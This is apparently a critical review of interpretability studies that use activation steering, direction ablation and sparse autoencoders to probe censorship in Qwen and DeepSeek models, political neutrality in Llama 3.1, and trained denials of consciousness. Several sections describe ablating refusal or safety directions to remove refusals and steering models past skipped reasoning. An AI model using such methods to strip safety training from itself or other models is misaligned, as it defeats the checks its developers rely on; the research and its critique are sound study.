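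The test could show only a small effect, because only six of the 32 original answers were evasive. The prompts were in English, and in another of Frank's tests DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4 and Phi-4-mini refused no English questions on these subjects. Human raters classed 78% of DeepSeek-R1's answers in Chinese as propaganda, so ablation would have had much more to remove in that language. The English results do show that ablating the direction did not erase these models' knowledge of the events, since none named a wrong event afterwards.

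Qwen3-8B behaved very differently, replacing Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor and the Hundred Flowers campaign with Waterloo. Frank reports that 72% of its answers gave wrong events or dates, but in the breakdown of the 96 answers, 39% had a wrong event and 20% a wrong date, a total of 59%. The total reaches about 72% only if it includes the 14% that lost the topic altogether. Another 19% were garbled, and 1% were accurate.

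Frank's explanation is that in Qwen3-8B the direction carries knowledge of the event as well as the signal to censor it, so that removing one removes the other. This may be right, but the strength of the intervention offers another explanation. Frank multiplied the subtraction in ordinary ablation by a factor α, which leaves a component along v of

(1 − α)(h·v)

At α = 1 the component is zero. For Qwen3-8B, Frank used values from 2 to 20, which reverse the component's sign. At α = 2 it has its original size, and at α = 8 it is seven times as large. These values steer the model away from the sensitive questions and towards the controls, which were about other subjects. This could make the model treat a question about Tiananmen as a question about something else, and Pearl Harbor would then be a topic injected by the steering, not a sign of lost knowledge.

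Frank points out that ablating the safety direction in Qwen3-8B produced no wrong events. But the safety direction doesn't run from one set of historical subjects to another, so reversing it probably wouldn't change the subject. Breaking down the errors by strength, including α = 1, would help decide between the two explanations.

The evidence that ablation removes Qwen3-8B's refusals is also uneven. Ablating a direction fitted to Tiananmen questions cut refusals on that topic from about 100% to zero. Ablating a direction fitted to eight topics cut refusals on 72 prompts only from 23.6% to about 18.4%, or by roughly four answers. Ablating a sentiment, formality or random direction changed the number of refusals by at most two. Frank had also used half of the Tiananmen test prompts to choose the ablation strength, and so repeated the test with separate prompts. But the model refused none of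 the ten new test prompts even without ablation, so the repeat could not show that ablation removes refusals.

The control directions have the same problem in DeepSeek-R1. The model refused only 2 of 48 prompts at baseline, and the largest change from a control direction was also two refusals. With so few baseline refusals, the comparison can't show whether the political direction's effect differs from that of the control directions.

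### Steering past skipped reasoning

Censorship is easier to study in models that write out their reasoning, because its effects can be visible there. Cyberey and Evans examined three Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. On questions sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party, these models skipped their reasoning 60–75% of the time, compared with at most about 5% for harmful requests and 3% for harmless ones. Nearly every refusal of a sensitive question came without reasoning. Many of the other answers without reasoning repeated the government's position.

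Cyberey and Evans used this mark to build a direction for skipping, then steered one model away from it. This comes close to steering the model's willingness to answer without pushing it toward either side, so the results are more interesting than those of ordinary for/against steering. The account of 4 June 1989 came from this experiment and is good evidence that training had suppressed the model's knowledge without deleting it.

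Cyberey and Evans's Taiwan example is weaker evidence for a retained position. The prompt asked for persuasive arguments that Taiwan should break away from China. Without steering, the model skipped its reasoning and stated Beijing's position that Taiwan belongs to China. With weak steering, it reasoned about the request but still proposed making Taiwan a special province of China. With stronger steering, it argued for independence, which they describe as the model recognising Taiwan as an independent nation.

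But the prompt had asked for those arguments, and a model that follows instructions would write them whatever its own position. The reasoning behind the final answer was also inconsistent. It included the claims that Taiwan had always been Chinese territory and that Taiwan gained international recognition as an independent nation in 1971. The second claim is false; in 1971 the United Nations gave China's seat to the People's Republic.

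Asking the model to argue for Taiwan's unification with China, under the same steering, would show whether steering had restored a position or only compliance. If the model argues equally well for unification, its answer about independence isn't evidence of which side it favours. A plain question about Taiwan's status would be a better test because it doesn't specify a conclusion. Cyberey and Evans's main text includes neither test, and no comparison with random directions.

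Another example suggests that restoring the reasoning doesn't guarantee an answer. When a user asked for coded jokes about Xi Jinping and Winnie the Pooh, moderate steering made the model reason about the request, but it still refused. Under stronger steering, it attempted the jokes but wrongly made Winnie the Pooh a baker.

### Uneven success, side effects and self-correction

Failure to steer a model is weak evidence that it has lost a position, because steering often fails even on behaviour that models show openly. Ong and colleagues tried to steer 67 behaviours, from concision to refusal, in three models, and only 52, 52 and 47 responded reliably. Braun notes that even when steering works on average, it may have a negligible effect on individual prompts, or the opposite of the intended one. So before treating a null result as meaningful, a researcher should check that the same method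 can reverse a position that the suppressed model still states.

Bas and Novak argue that steering works better on dispositions than on knowledge. For personality traits, steered answers scored 90.8 out of 100, compared with 87.9 when Llama was prompted instead. For imitations of public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. If they are right, positions may be easy to inject, since taking a side needs less specific knowledge than imitating a public figure.

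The pattern is less clear than these averages suggest. Bas and Novak describe response curves in which personality traits peak lower than stock characters such as pirates, but the characters average only 67.1. All the results also come from one layer of one model. Results for public figures are poor in both comparisons, so that part of the finding looks more reliable.

Steering also changes behaviours the researcher did not target. Ong and colleagues had another language model score the answers for all 67 behaviours, and found that steering one behaviour significantly changed the other in 33–50% of pairs. The effects within a pair could run in opposite directions. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

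About 64% of the variation in these effects followed one pattern, in which steering tended to make answers either more terse or more elaborate, with more explanation and initiative. This matters for political neutrality because a model steered toward terseness may leave out one side of a debate, and a judge might then record a position unrelated to the steering direction. A researcher can check for this by steering on uncontroversial questions and seeing whether those answers also become shorter or lose their qualifications.

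Similarity between directions predicts these side effects poorly, explaining at most 23% of the variation in the coupling across several similarity measures. Steering along a direction with a low cosine similarity to the refusal direction could still change refusal. A position direction that is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction may therefore still work by weakening refusal.

Sometimes a model reverses the effect of steering partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards unrelated ones. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B answered a question about probability by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation while the steering continued. Llama 3.3 70B restarted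 and improved its answer in 3.8% of steered trials, compared with under 1% for four smaller models. No model restarted in 7,892 trials without steering.

McKenzie and colleagues found that such a correction is largely a reaction to the text already written, which makes it weak evidence that the model is rejecting a position that is not its own. When they gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it corrected itself in 7–13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model in the same comparison. But after correcting itself, the steered model stayed on topic better than it did after on-topic text of the same length that did not come from a self-correction, which is harder to explain as a reaction to the text.

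These corrections concerned irrelevant subjects, so the same rates may not apply to political positions. A suppressed model might retract a steered statement because it clashed with the neutral style the model had learned, whether the model had retained that position or never held it. Comparing retractions in the suppressed model and its twin, for both sides of the question, would show whether the suppressed model handles its old position differently.

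### Sufficient and necessary directions

Steering tests only whether a direction is sufficient for a behaviour, that is, whether pushing a model's activations along it produces the behaviour. Ablation tests whether the direction is necessary, by removing it and checking whether the behaviour disappears.

Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, tests both necessity and sufficiency with activations the model itself produced, which avoids pushes of unnatural size. The study looks for attention heads that help turn the detection of sensitive content into a refusal. The necessity test replaces one head's activation on a sensitive prompt with its activation on a matched control prompt. The sufficiency test puts the head's activation from the sensitive prompt into the control. Frank then measured how much each swap changed the probability of an ordinary answer, as a share of the original gap between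 the two prompts.

In Qwen3-8B, the head with the strongest combined result among ten candidates scored 1.13% for necessity and 0.34% for sufficiency. The best candidates in two other models scored higher, with 3.37% for necessity and 3.31% for sufficiency in one, and 8.45% and 1.34% in the other. The Qwen result was far beyond what chance would produce, but all of these shares are small. Frank interprets such heads as triggers for a process that many later heads carry out.

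The effects on the models' answers match this pattern in one model but not in another. In Phi-4-mini, people classed all 33 baseline answers to harmful requests as refusals. After an intervention on a single head, 32 of 33 were still refusals, but after an intervention on ten heads in different layers, only 8 were. In Gemma 2 2B, even a broad intervention reduced refusals only from 30 of 30 to 29, according to an automated count. A statistically clear internal effect may therefore make no visible difference to what the model writes.

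The Phi result also shows why a failed ablation is hard to interpret. If several components can produce the same behaviour, removing any one of them changes little, so each looks unnecessary. The same could happen with a position that a model encodes along several directions. A researcher who ablated one direction would leave the others intact, and might wrongly conclude that the model did not use the ablated one.

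Further training can also change whether a direction is necessary for a behaviour. *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?* describes experiments on five models with steering built permanently into their weights, either to remove a refusal direction or to strengthen a direction for brevity. The models were then trained further. When the new training data contradicted the steered behaviour, much of the old behaviour came back, even though less than 2% of the change to the weights was undone. Training probably built another route to the same behaviour, so the removed direction was no longer necessary for it, if it ever had been.

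To test whether a direction is necessary for stating a suppressed position, researchers can ablate it in the base model, which still states the position. If the base model then stops stating the position, but continues to state it when control directions are ablated, it was using that direction. Steering the suppressed model along the same direction could then reactivate the original mechanism, provided training has not moved the direction. If the base model still states the position after the ablation, as it did for Tam's Medicare prompt, the direction was not necessary. Steering along it may still make the suppressed model state the position, but that would be poor evidence that the original position had survived training.

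## Political neutrality in Llama 3.1: a direction that remains while the output changes

Tam's *The Neutral Mask* uses a probe and steering to study the political neutrality of instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Tam concludes that training left a partisan direction in the model but severed its link to the output. The paper gives good evidence that the tuned model has this direction, but much weaker evidence that training severed the link.

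Meta made the tuned model from the base model in several rounds. Each round combined supervised fine-tuning on example answers, rejection sampling (which keeps the best of several generated answers) and direct preference optimisation (which makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones). Meta did not use reinforcement learning.

### Partisan scores before and after tuning

Tam gave both models 84 prompts, most of them unfinished sentences, on contested policies, history, science and everyday matters such as cooking a steak. The partisan score of an activation h at layer 18 is

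s = h·ω

where ω is the weight vector of the probe from Tam's earlier study of congressional tweets. Positive scores lie on the Republican side. Republican tweets averaged 0.080 and Democratic tweets −0.086.

| Score on the 84 prompts | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |
| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |

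The base model scored highest on "The Heritage Foundation promotes", which it completed in the voice of the conservative think tank. It scored lowest on "The ACLU fights for", which it completed as a member of the civil liberties group, writing "we". It scored −0.486 on the abortion prompt. These three prompts account for about 44% of the base model's variance. Without them, its standard deviation would be about 0.18, still more than twice the tuned model's, so a few extreme prompts don't account for all of the narrowing.

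The tuned model described the Heritage Foundation as a conservative think tank and listed its positions, and it treated the ACLU the same way. Tam reports that the model's text was neutral on all 84 prompts but does not describe any independent rating of that text.

Tam fitted the probe only on the tuned model, and warns that the base model's scores therefore have no established partisan meaning. This also weakens the claim that the direction survived training, because training could have created it, as Gupta and colleagues found for most of their sycophancy directions. A simple check would be to run the same tweets through the base model and compute the AUC along ω. An AUC close to the tuned model's 0.935 would show that the direction separates the parties in both models. Fitting a probe on the base model and applying it to the tuned one would test more directly whether the direction survived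 training.

### The format of the prompts

The narrower spread may also come from how the prompts were formatted for the two models, which Tam does not specify. An instruction-tuned Llama normally receives a user's message between special markers, the last of which opens the assistant's turn. The replies suggest that Tam used this format, because the tuned model usually restarts the sentence instead of continuing it. For example, it answered "The Heritage Foundation promotes" with "The Heritage Foundation is a conservative think tank".

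In Tam's earlier study, the same tuned model continued such sentences directly. With the partisan direction ablated, it completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a step back for patient care and physician autonomy". The prompt appears to have been a bare sentence without chat markers. If so, some of the neutrality in the later study may depend on the chat format. The ablation could also have affected the answer, so this example only raises the possibility.

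The prompt format matters for the scores as well as the text. If Tam read each activation at the last token of the formatted prompt, that token was the same for every prompt in the tuned model but varied in the base model, where it was a word such as "be", "would" or "promotes". Activations at an identical token probably differ less from prompt to prompt, so the scores could bunch together even if training had not changed the model's politics.

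A researcher could separate the two effects by giving each model every prompt both with and without the markers, and reading the score at the last word of the unfinished sentence. If the tuned model's scores still had a much smaller spread in the same format and at the same word, the format could not be the cause.

### The five policy features

To find out what the partisan score consists of, Tam used a sparse autoencoder. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, define one by two equations. In this section's notation, an encoder turns the activation h into a list of feature activations a, and a decoder rebuilds h from that list:

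a = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

In Tam's version, h has 4,096 numbers and a has 32,768, one per feature. The function σ keeps the 64 largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so ĥ is a constant vector, b_dec, plus a weighted sum of at most 64 directions. Training adjusts the weights until ĥ is close to h.

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats the features as linear probes without known labels, and cautions that they may not be exhaustive. Researchers usually name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Tam's features also lose some of the partisan information. At layer 18, a probe on the feature activations had an AUC of 0.911, compared with 0.935 for a probe on the full activations.

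Tam identified five features with recognisable policy content, including the features for anti-administration attacks and voting rights described earlier. The others responded to Republican opposition rhetoric, to crime and inflation, and to social justice arguments about abortion and guns. In the tuned model, none of the five was active on any of the 84 prompts.

The five features were hardly active in the base model either. Tam reports that the anti-administration feature activated on the Heritage Foundation prompt and the abortion-and-guns feature on six prompts. Three of those six were about abortion, the ACLU and Planned Parenthood. The other three, about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car, had no obvious political content. Across 420 combinations of five features and 84 prompts, Tam therefore reports seven activations in the base model and none in the other.

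This autoencoder sets every feature outside the top 64 to exactly zero. If the 64th-largest activation is 0.50, a policy feature at 0.51 keeps its value, while one at 0.49 becomes zero. Tam stresses that the features were exactly zero in the tuned model, not merely weaker, but a slight weakening, or a slight strengthening of other features, could have produced those zeros.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) describes a related error in comparing the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A crosscoder learns one set of features for both models but gives each feature a separate direction in each model. A penalty commonly used to train crosscoders can shrink a feature's direction to zero in the base model even when that model has the concept, which makes the feature look like something chat training created. The base model's version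 of the concept can also end up spread over other features. Minder and colleagues detected these cases by measuring how much the supposedly missing feature helped to reconstruct the base model's activations.

Tam could run a similar check by computing the component of the tuned model's activations along each policy feature's direction, without the top-64 cutoff. The tuned model has not lost these features altogether, since Tam's autoencoder learned them from that model's activations on congressional tweets, where they respond strongly. Tam found them absent only on the 84 prompts, at the token where Tam read the activations.

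The two models also used different features overall. Across the prompts, 706 features were active at least once in the base model and 244 in the tuned model, and on an average prompt the models shared only 18 of the 64 active features. Tam attributes this to training. The chat format could produce a similar pattern, since an identical final token would activate many of the same features on every prompt. In Gemma, Minder and colleagues found that chat-format tokens were important to the features specific to the chat model.

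### A Republican score without a Republican position

The tuned model's mean score of 0.169 is further to the Republican side than the average Republican tweet, yet the text is balanced. Tam explains the mismatch by splitting the score into three parts:

h·ω = b_dec·ω + Σ aᵢ(dᵢ·ω) + ε·ω

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and ε is the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. On average, the constant contributes 0.114, or 68% of the score, the features contribute 0.041, and the error contributes 0.013.

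As Tam says, the constant is the same for every prompt and so can't indicate a position on any of them. Tam also says that it reflects where congressional tweets fall on the partisan axis, because the autoencoder learned it from them, but that can't be quite right. The constant is 0.114, while the average score of all the tweets must lie between the two party averages, −0.086 and 0.080. A learned constant can differ from the average of the data because the features active on the tweets also shift the reconstruction.

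It is also the same for both models, since Tam used one autoencoder. So although it makes up most of the 0.169, it can't explain why the tuned model's mean is 0.068 higher than the base model's. That difference has to come from the features and the error.

On a typical prompt, about 34 features pushed the tuned model's score towards the Republican side by a combined 0.232, and about 30 pushed it towards the Democratic side by 0.191. The difference is 0.041, and a single feature, number 32143, contributes about 0.03 of it. The tweets that activate this feature most strongly contain numbered points, lettered sub-points and cited statistics, on subjects from the withdrawal from Afghanistan to fentanyl. Of the 20 tweets Tam counted, 18 were Republican. Tam concludes that the feature detects formal style, which the tuned model uses in most of its answers and Republicans happened to use more in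 these tweets.

This reading is plausible. The feature was the largest contributor on 83 of the 84 prompts, whatever their subject, and a hidden conservative position would be unlikely to appear with similar strength on nearly all of them. But the exact size of the feature's contribution is uncertain. Tam gives its alignment with ω as 0.027, while the steering results imply 0.44/6, or about 0.073. At the higher value, it would contribute about 0.09, more than twice the net total for all features. The values may differ because one calculation used the feature's raw direction and the other used a version scaled to length 1.

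Scoring the same policy description written as a paragraph and as a numbered list would test the explanation directly. If the list scored further to the Republican side, style would be affecting the score. Style might then also explain some of the narrowing from 0.235 to 0.07, because the tuned model answers nearly everything in the same format while the base model switches between advocacy, news copy and recipes.

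### Testing whether training severed the link

Tam then steered both models at layer 18 on 12 prompts, using the full partisan direction and five individual features. Two were policy features, and three were what Tam calls register features, which reflect style. Applying each at strengths of −6, −3, 0, 3 and 6 produced 360 texts per model. The table lists the change in partisan score at strength 6.

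| Direction | Tam's description | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Full partisan direction | Control condition | 12.00 |
| Feature 9036 | Policy: anti-Biden rhetoric | 1.46 |
| Feature 19268 | Policy: progressive advocacy | −1.28 |
| Feature 25717 | Style: energy, taxes and spending | 1.29 |
| Feature 9202 | Style: institutional voice | −1.16 |
| Feature 32143 | Style: formal discourse | 0.44 |

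These changes were identical in the two models, and Tam counts this as evidence that the tuned model's representations still respond to steering. But, as the first section explained, a push of strength α along a direction d changes the score by α(d·ω) in any model. Tam acknowledges this but still draws the conclusion. Measuring the score several layers after the push would be informative, because the two models could differ there. If the change persisted to the last layers of the tuned model without affecting the text, the link between the representations and the output would be broken late in the network. If the change faded before then, the intermediate layers would be counteracting it.

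That leaves the generated text as the evidence that the link between the feature and the output was severed. Without steering, the base model described federal diversity programmes as "not only a good idea" but the law. When Tam steered it along the anti-Biden feature, its output clearly reversed, to the claim that the programmes "are a joke". The tuned model, steered the same way, described the programmes neutrally.

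The other political examples show less of a contrast. When the base model was steered along the progressive feature, its output called the diversity programmes a moral imperative and abortion access "a right, not a privilege". Its unsteered output had also supported both, using the same words about abortion. Steering therefore changed the base model's position in only one of the three political examples. Tam says the pattern holds across prompts but gives no counts.

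The tuned model's text still changed slightly under steering. With the anti-Biden feature, it described a workplace that respects employees' differences, and with the progressive feature, it mentioned "historical and systemic barriers". Tam calls this a subtle shift in framing. It could be random variation between two generated texts, but if steering caused it, the features still have a weak effect on the model's output.

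Pushing along a policy feature is also a poor test of the partisan direction. The strongest policy feature moved the score about an eighth as far as the full direction did (1.46 against 12.00). If both pushes had the same length, the cosine between the two directions is 1.46/12, or about 0.12, so they are 83° apart and nearly all of the policy push went in directions that don't affect the partisan probe's score. Still, 1.46 is about nine times the gap between the average scores of Republican and Democratic tweets, so the push was not small on the probe's scale.

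Tam ran the obvious test, steering both models along the full direction, but shows none of the text they wrote. In Tam's earlier study, steering along the same direction did change the tuned model's answers, for example on Medicare for All. *The Neutral Mask* cites this result as a sign that the neutrality is fragile. But steering at layer 18 can change the text only if some route from that layer to the output still works, so the result also contradicts the claim that training severed that route. We can't compare steering strengths across the two studies because one gives them as fractions of the activation's length and the other in absolute units.

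The tuned model may just need stronger steering along these features. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that different features need different steering strengths to change behaviour. When no tested strength is enough, it records the threshold only as above the highest strength tried. By the same rule, Tam's experiment puts the tuned model's threshold above 6 and doesn't show that it has none.

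The way Tam chose the features may also have contributed. Tam selected the policy features for how well they distinguished the parties' tweets, and named them by reading those tweets. Arad and colleagues found, in Gemma 2, that features that reliably detect something in the input rarely have a clear effect on the output. Discarding features with little effect on the output made steering two to three times as successful. The anti-Biden feature did change the base model's text, so the selection method can't be the whole explanation, but the features may have less effect on the tuned model's output.

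An independent experiment also suggests that political directions can still affect the tuned model's answers. Gurgurov and colleagues steered instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B along a liberal–conservative direction in each of 256 attention heads, a quarter of the total, while it took the Political Compass Test. Its answers moved towards the chosen side with all 11 wordings of the prompt. Steering may have injected those positions, but even injected positions could reach the output only through a working route. However, several of the layers with the most accurate probes were between 26 and 31. If the break lies between layer 18 and those layers, some of the steering would have bypassed it.

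The link may instead be intact, with later layers counteracting the steering. McKenzie and colleagues identified 26 sparse autoencoder features involved in Llama 3.3 70B's recoveries from off-topic steering, and switching them off reduced the rate of repeated attempts at an answer by 25%. If researchers could find features with a similar role in political neutrality, they could switch them off while steering the tuned model. Partisan text would then suggest that later layers had been counteracting the steering, since switching off those features would have no effect if the link were cut.

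### What training suppressed

The tuned model doesn't stay neutral in every format. When Gurgurov and colleagues made it choose between agreeing and disagreeing in English, it nearly always picked a side. Tam argues that the left-wing lean reported by other studies may be an artefact of such forced choices, which leave no room for a balanced answer. However, the effect of format probably depends on the model. Gurgurov and colleagues also describe a 2024 comparison by Röttger and colleagues in which Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 expressed more ideology in open-ended answers, while multiple-choice questions often led to neutrality or refusal.

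Forced choices can also reveal a position that differs from the base model's. Gurgurov and colleagues cite Santurkar and colleagues, who asked earlier language models 1,498 US opinion questions and found that base models leaned conservative while models tuned on human feedback leaned left. If the same happened in Llama 3.1, training replaced some of the model's positions as well as discouraging it from stating them. Nobody has shown this for Tam's prompts, but asking the base and tuned versions of Llama the same forced-choice questions would be a simple test.

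The base model also may not have held any one position for training to suppress. It defended abortion access and attacked Medicare for All. A single person could believe both, but the texts read like the work of different people, and each prompt could open a document by a different author. The Medicare text warned that Americans would not be fooled by the Democrats' latest attempt, while the text on Donald Trump's presidency called it a disaster for the environment and credited the Biden administration with undoing the damage. When the prompt was about the Heritage Foundation or the ACLU, the model wrote in that organisation's voice.

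The wording may even have decided the answer on abortion, since supporters use the phrase "abortion access" more than opponents do. To test for a stable position, a researcher could generate 100 continuations for each of several wordings, such as "Abortion access in America should be" and "The law on abortion in America should", and count how many take each side. If 90 of the 100 supported access under every wording, the base model would have a position that later training could suppress. If the majority changed sides with the wording, there would be no single answer for a probe to recover in the tuned model, and steering it towards support for abortion access would only make it write like one of the many authors in the base model's training data.

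## Denial of consciousness: what steering brings back

Many developers train their models to deny being conscious. DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, describes a quiet consensus among the major AI companies that models should deny consciousness, subjective experience and real preferences, and measures such denials in 115 models. One reason for this training is that a chatbot that claims to have feelings can mislead its users. Whether language models are conscious is disputed, and no measurement settles it, so experiments can only study what models claim and what their activations encode about the claim.

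This makes the denial a good test case for suppression. Two groups have reported that changing a model's activations brings back claims of consciousness. Their results raise the usual question of whether steering uncovered a position or injected one. Readers can judge these results without deciding whether any model is conscious.

### Minds in chatbots, cars and mountains

In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) asked the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B to rate from 0 to 10 whether they were conscious, sentient, an agent and a person, and whether they had a soul. They also used a questionnaire about other things, such as how far a car has free will or the ocean has consciousness.

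The models answered each question 100 times in each of three conditions: unmodified, with the safety direction ablated, and steered along a "consciousness vector". The human comparison data came from 500 US residents who in 2023 answered the questions about chatbots, technology, natural objects and animals.

| Mind attributed to | People | Unmodified models | Safety direction ablated | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
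| The model itself | not asked | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 |
| Chatbots | 2.57 | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 |
| Technology, such as cars | 1.86 | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 |
| Natural objects, such as mountains | 2.36 | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 |
| Animals | 6.25 | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 |
| Humans | not asked | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 |

Average belief in 13 supernatural things also rose, from 1.20 in the unmodified models to 1.63 after ablation and 2.11 under steering, on a scale from 0 to 3. Belief in God rose from 4.58 to 4.81 after ablation and 5.01 under steering. The results give the scale for belief in God as 1 to 6, but part of the supplement gives it as 0 to 10.

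Kim and colleagues also asked the models 95 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. When asked whether there is life after death, on a scale from −1 (no) to 1 (yes), the unmodified models averaged −0.73, the ablated models −0.07, the steered models 0.53 and humans 0.61. Kim and colleagues conclude that safety training suppresses harmless beliefs about animals, nature and religion along with claims of consciousness.

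Kim and colleagues also report that the models' reasoning stayed intact. This is true of ablation, which did not significantly change scores on general knowledge or on reasoning about other people's thoughts. But steering significantly lowered the score on one of the two tests of reasoning about thoughts, from 40.5% to about 34%. It lowered the general knowledge score by only 2 points, but they had chosen steering settings that kept that score within 4 points of the unmodified model's.

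### Whether steering restored anything

The word "restores" implies that the models made these claims before safety training, but Kim and colleagues never asked a base model the questions. They used the base version of Llama only to compare directions. They say they had no base versions of the Gemma models, although Minder and colleagues had compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. An instruction-tuned model with one direction ablated is a poor substitute for a base model because it keeps everything else it learned in post-training.

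There is some evidence that base models claim to be conscious. Berg and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues in which a base model with 52 billion parameters agreed with "I have phenomenal consciousness" more consistently than with the study's political and philosophical statements. This makes suppression plausible in general, but it doesn't show what Llama 3 or Gemma 2 would have answered.

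The steering vector is the difference between the mean activations for text that affirms the model's consciousness and text that denies it. Kim and colleagues then looked for a layer and a strength that raised the model's ratings of its own mind by 2 to 7 points on a separate set of questions, preferring larger effects. The rise from 2.17 to 7.04 therefore mostly confirms that the search worked, and any evidence that steering restored an outlook has to come from the other questions.

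On those questions, the steered models gave nearly the same answer to everything. The unmodified models' averages ranged from 1.88 for technology to 7.00 for humans, and the steered models' from 6.82 to 7.54. Steered Gemma 2 2B even attributed more mind to natural objects (7.36) and technology (7.14) than to humans (6.79). The ratings for supernatural beliefs also converged. They ranged from 0.84 for vampires to 1.82 for hypnotism without steering, and from 2.05 to 2.16 with it, where 2 means "probably does exist".

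Kim and colleagues treat the stable score for humans as a sign that steering is selective. But if steering pushes every rating towards 7, a rating that starts at 7.00 will hardly move.

Steering brought only the rating for animals closer to the human average, and ablation brought it closer than steering did. For chatbots, technology and natural objects, the unmodified models' ratings were within 0.2 points of the human average, and steering raised them to 4.4 to 5.0 points above it.

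The General Social Survey results look better for the claim, but the measure behind them can mislead. Kim and colleagues compared the share of people who chose each answer, p, with the model's probability for that answer, q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σ p ln(p/q)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows quickly when a model nearly rules out an answer that many people give. Suppose 60% of people answer yes to a question. A model that says yes 1% of the time has a divergence of 2.09, and one that says yes half the time has a divergence of 0.02. Steering could therefore make the answers much more "human" just by making the model less certain. This can't be the whole explanation, because the steered models answered yes about three quarters of the time on life after death, well above half.

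A general tendency to agree could explain more of the results. The survey can be used to check this because it includes statements worded in opposite directions, such as "I'm always optimistic about my future" and "I hardly ever expect things to go my way". A model that had become more agreeable would agree more with both. Kim and colleagues say that steering moved answers in a positive direction across all items. If this means the model agreed less with the pessimistic statements, a general tendency to agree can't be the cause. The questionnaire about minds has no reversed questions, so its results can't rule out this explanation.

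The models' ratings of themselves never differed significantly from their ratings of chatbots in general. Kim and colleagues take this as a possible sign of self-referential processing, partly because they find that both interventions raised ratings of technology and chatbots furthest above human levels. Their figures don't support that finding. Under steering, natural objects ended 4.6 points above the human average and chatbots 4.4, and after ablation, natural objects were further above it than either chatbots or technology. A model would also give matching ratings if it answered questions about itself from a general belief about chatbots.

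The averages also combine very different results from the three models. When asked whether it was conscious, the unmodified Llama already gave an average rating of 5.34, and ablation raised this to 6.29. In Gemma 2 2B, ablation raised the rating from 1.88 to 7.56, which accounts for 84% of the combined rise in the three models. In Gemma 2 9B, ablation raised it only from 0.00 to 0.15, while steering raised it to 5.98, so in that model the claim appeared only when the researchers pushed the activations towards it.

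### The geometry before and after tuning

Kim and colleagues also measured how instruction tuning changed the angles between directions in Llama 3 8B. The average angle between the safety direction and a direction for attributing minds to things widened from 100° to 110°. The angle between the safety direction and the consciousness direction widened from 94° to 100°. The angle between the safety direction and a direction for reasoning about other people's thoughts stayed at 86°. They infer that the tuned model represents claims about minds as if they were unsafe compliance.

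The placebo questions covered the same subjects but were about physical or functional properties, such as a robot's durability instead of its consciousness. With these questions, the cosine with the safety direction changed by 0.036, which was not significant, compared with −0.173 for questions about mental properties. Discussing robots and animals therefore can't explain the rotation.

This is the best-controlled part of the study, but the effect is small. The cosine of 100° is about −0.17, which squares to 0.03, so only about 3% of the consciousness direction's squared length lies along the safety direction after tuning. The p-values were also calculated as if the 32 layers were separate observations, although neighbouring layers are similar. The directions for minds come from ready-made answers that affirm or deny a claim, so they show how the model represents the claim, not whether the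 model would make it.

The placebo covers only the geometry. The steering result could be tested in the same way, by steering the models while asking about durability or about whether a stone is soft. If those ratings also rose to 7, the vector would be raising ratings in general. Kim and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that a change in claims about the self causes the other changes.

### Suppressing deception features

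Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, began by prompting seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models to "focus on any focus itself" and to keep feeding their output back into their input. They then asked what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was. In the control conditions, the models answered the same question after writing a history of the Roman Empire, after generating ideas about consciousness, or without a prior task. Another language model judged whether each answer reported an experience.

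Six of the seven models reported an experience in 66–100% of trials after the self-focus prompt and in 0–2% of trials in the control conditions. Claude 4 Opus also reported an experience in 100% of trials when it was asked the question directly, without the self-focus prompt.

The self-focus prompt also differed from the control prompts by telling the models not to drift into "abstract, third-person explanations". The usual denial, which begins with something like "As an AI language model", is such an explanation, so the prompt may have discouraged it. Berg and colleagues got similar results with other wordings, but each included a similar instruction.

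They then steered Llama 3.3 70B, using six sparse autoencoder features that respond to deception or role-play. After the self-focus prompt, they asked the model whether it was subjectively conscious and told it to answer honestly. In each trial they suppressed or amplified two to four of the features together. The model said it was conscious in 96% of the 50 trials with the features suppressed and 16% of the 50 with them amplified. After the control prompts, it never reported an experience in either setting (20 trials per condition).

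The same steering changed how truthfully the model answered TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. It answered 44% truthfully with the features suppressed and 20% with them amplified. Berg and colleagues suggest that the features may control honesty in general, and that the model may be role-playing when it denies experience rather than when it claims it.

### Honesty, role-play or agreement

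If the deception features do control honesty, suppressing them should make the model say what it represents as true. The TruthfulQA result fits this, but Berg and colleagues compare suppression with amplification and give no score for the unsteered model. The difference could therefore come entirely from amplification lowering the score.

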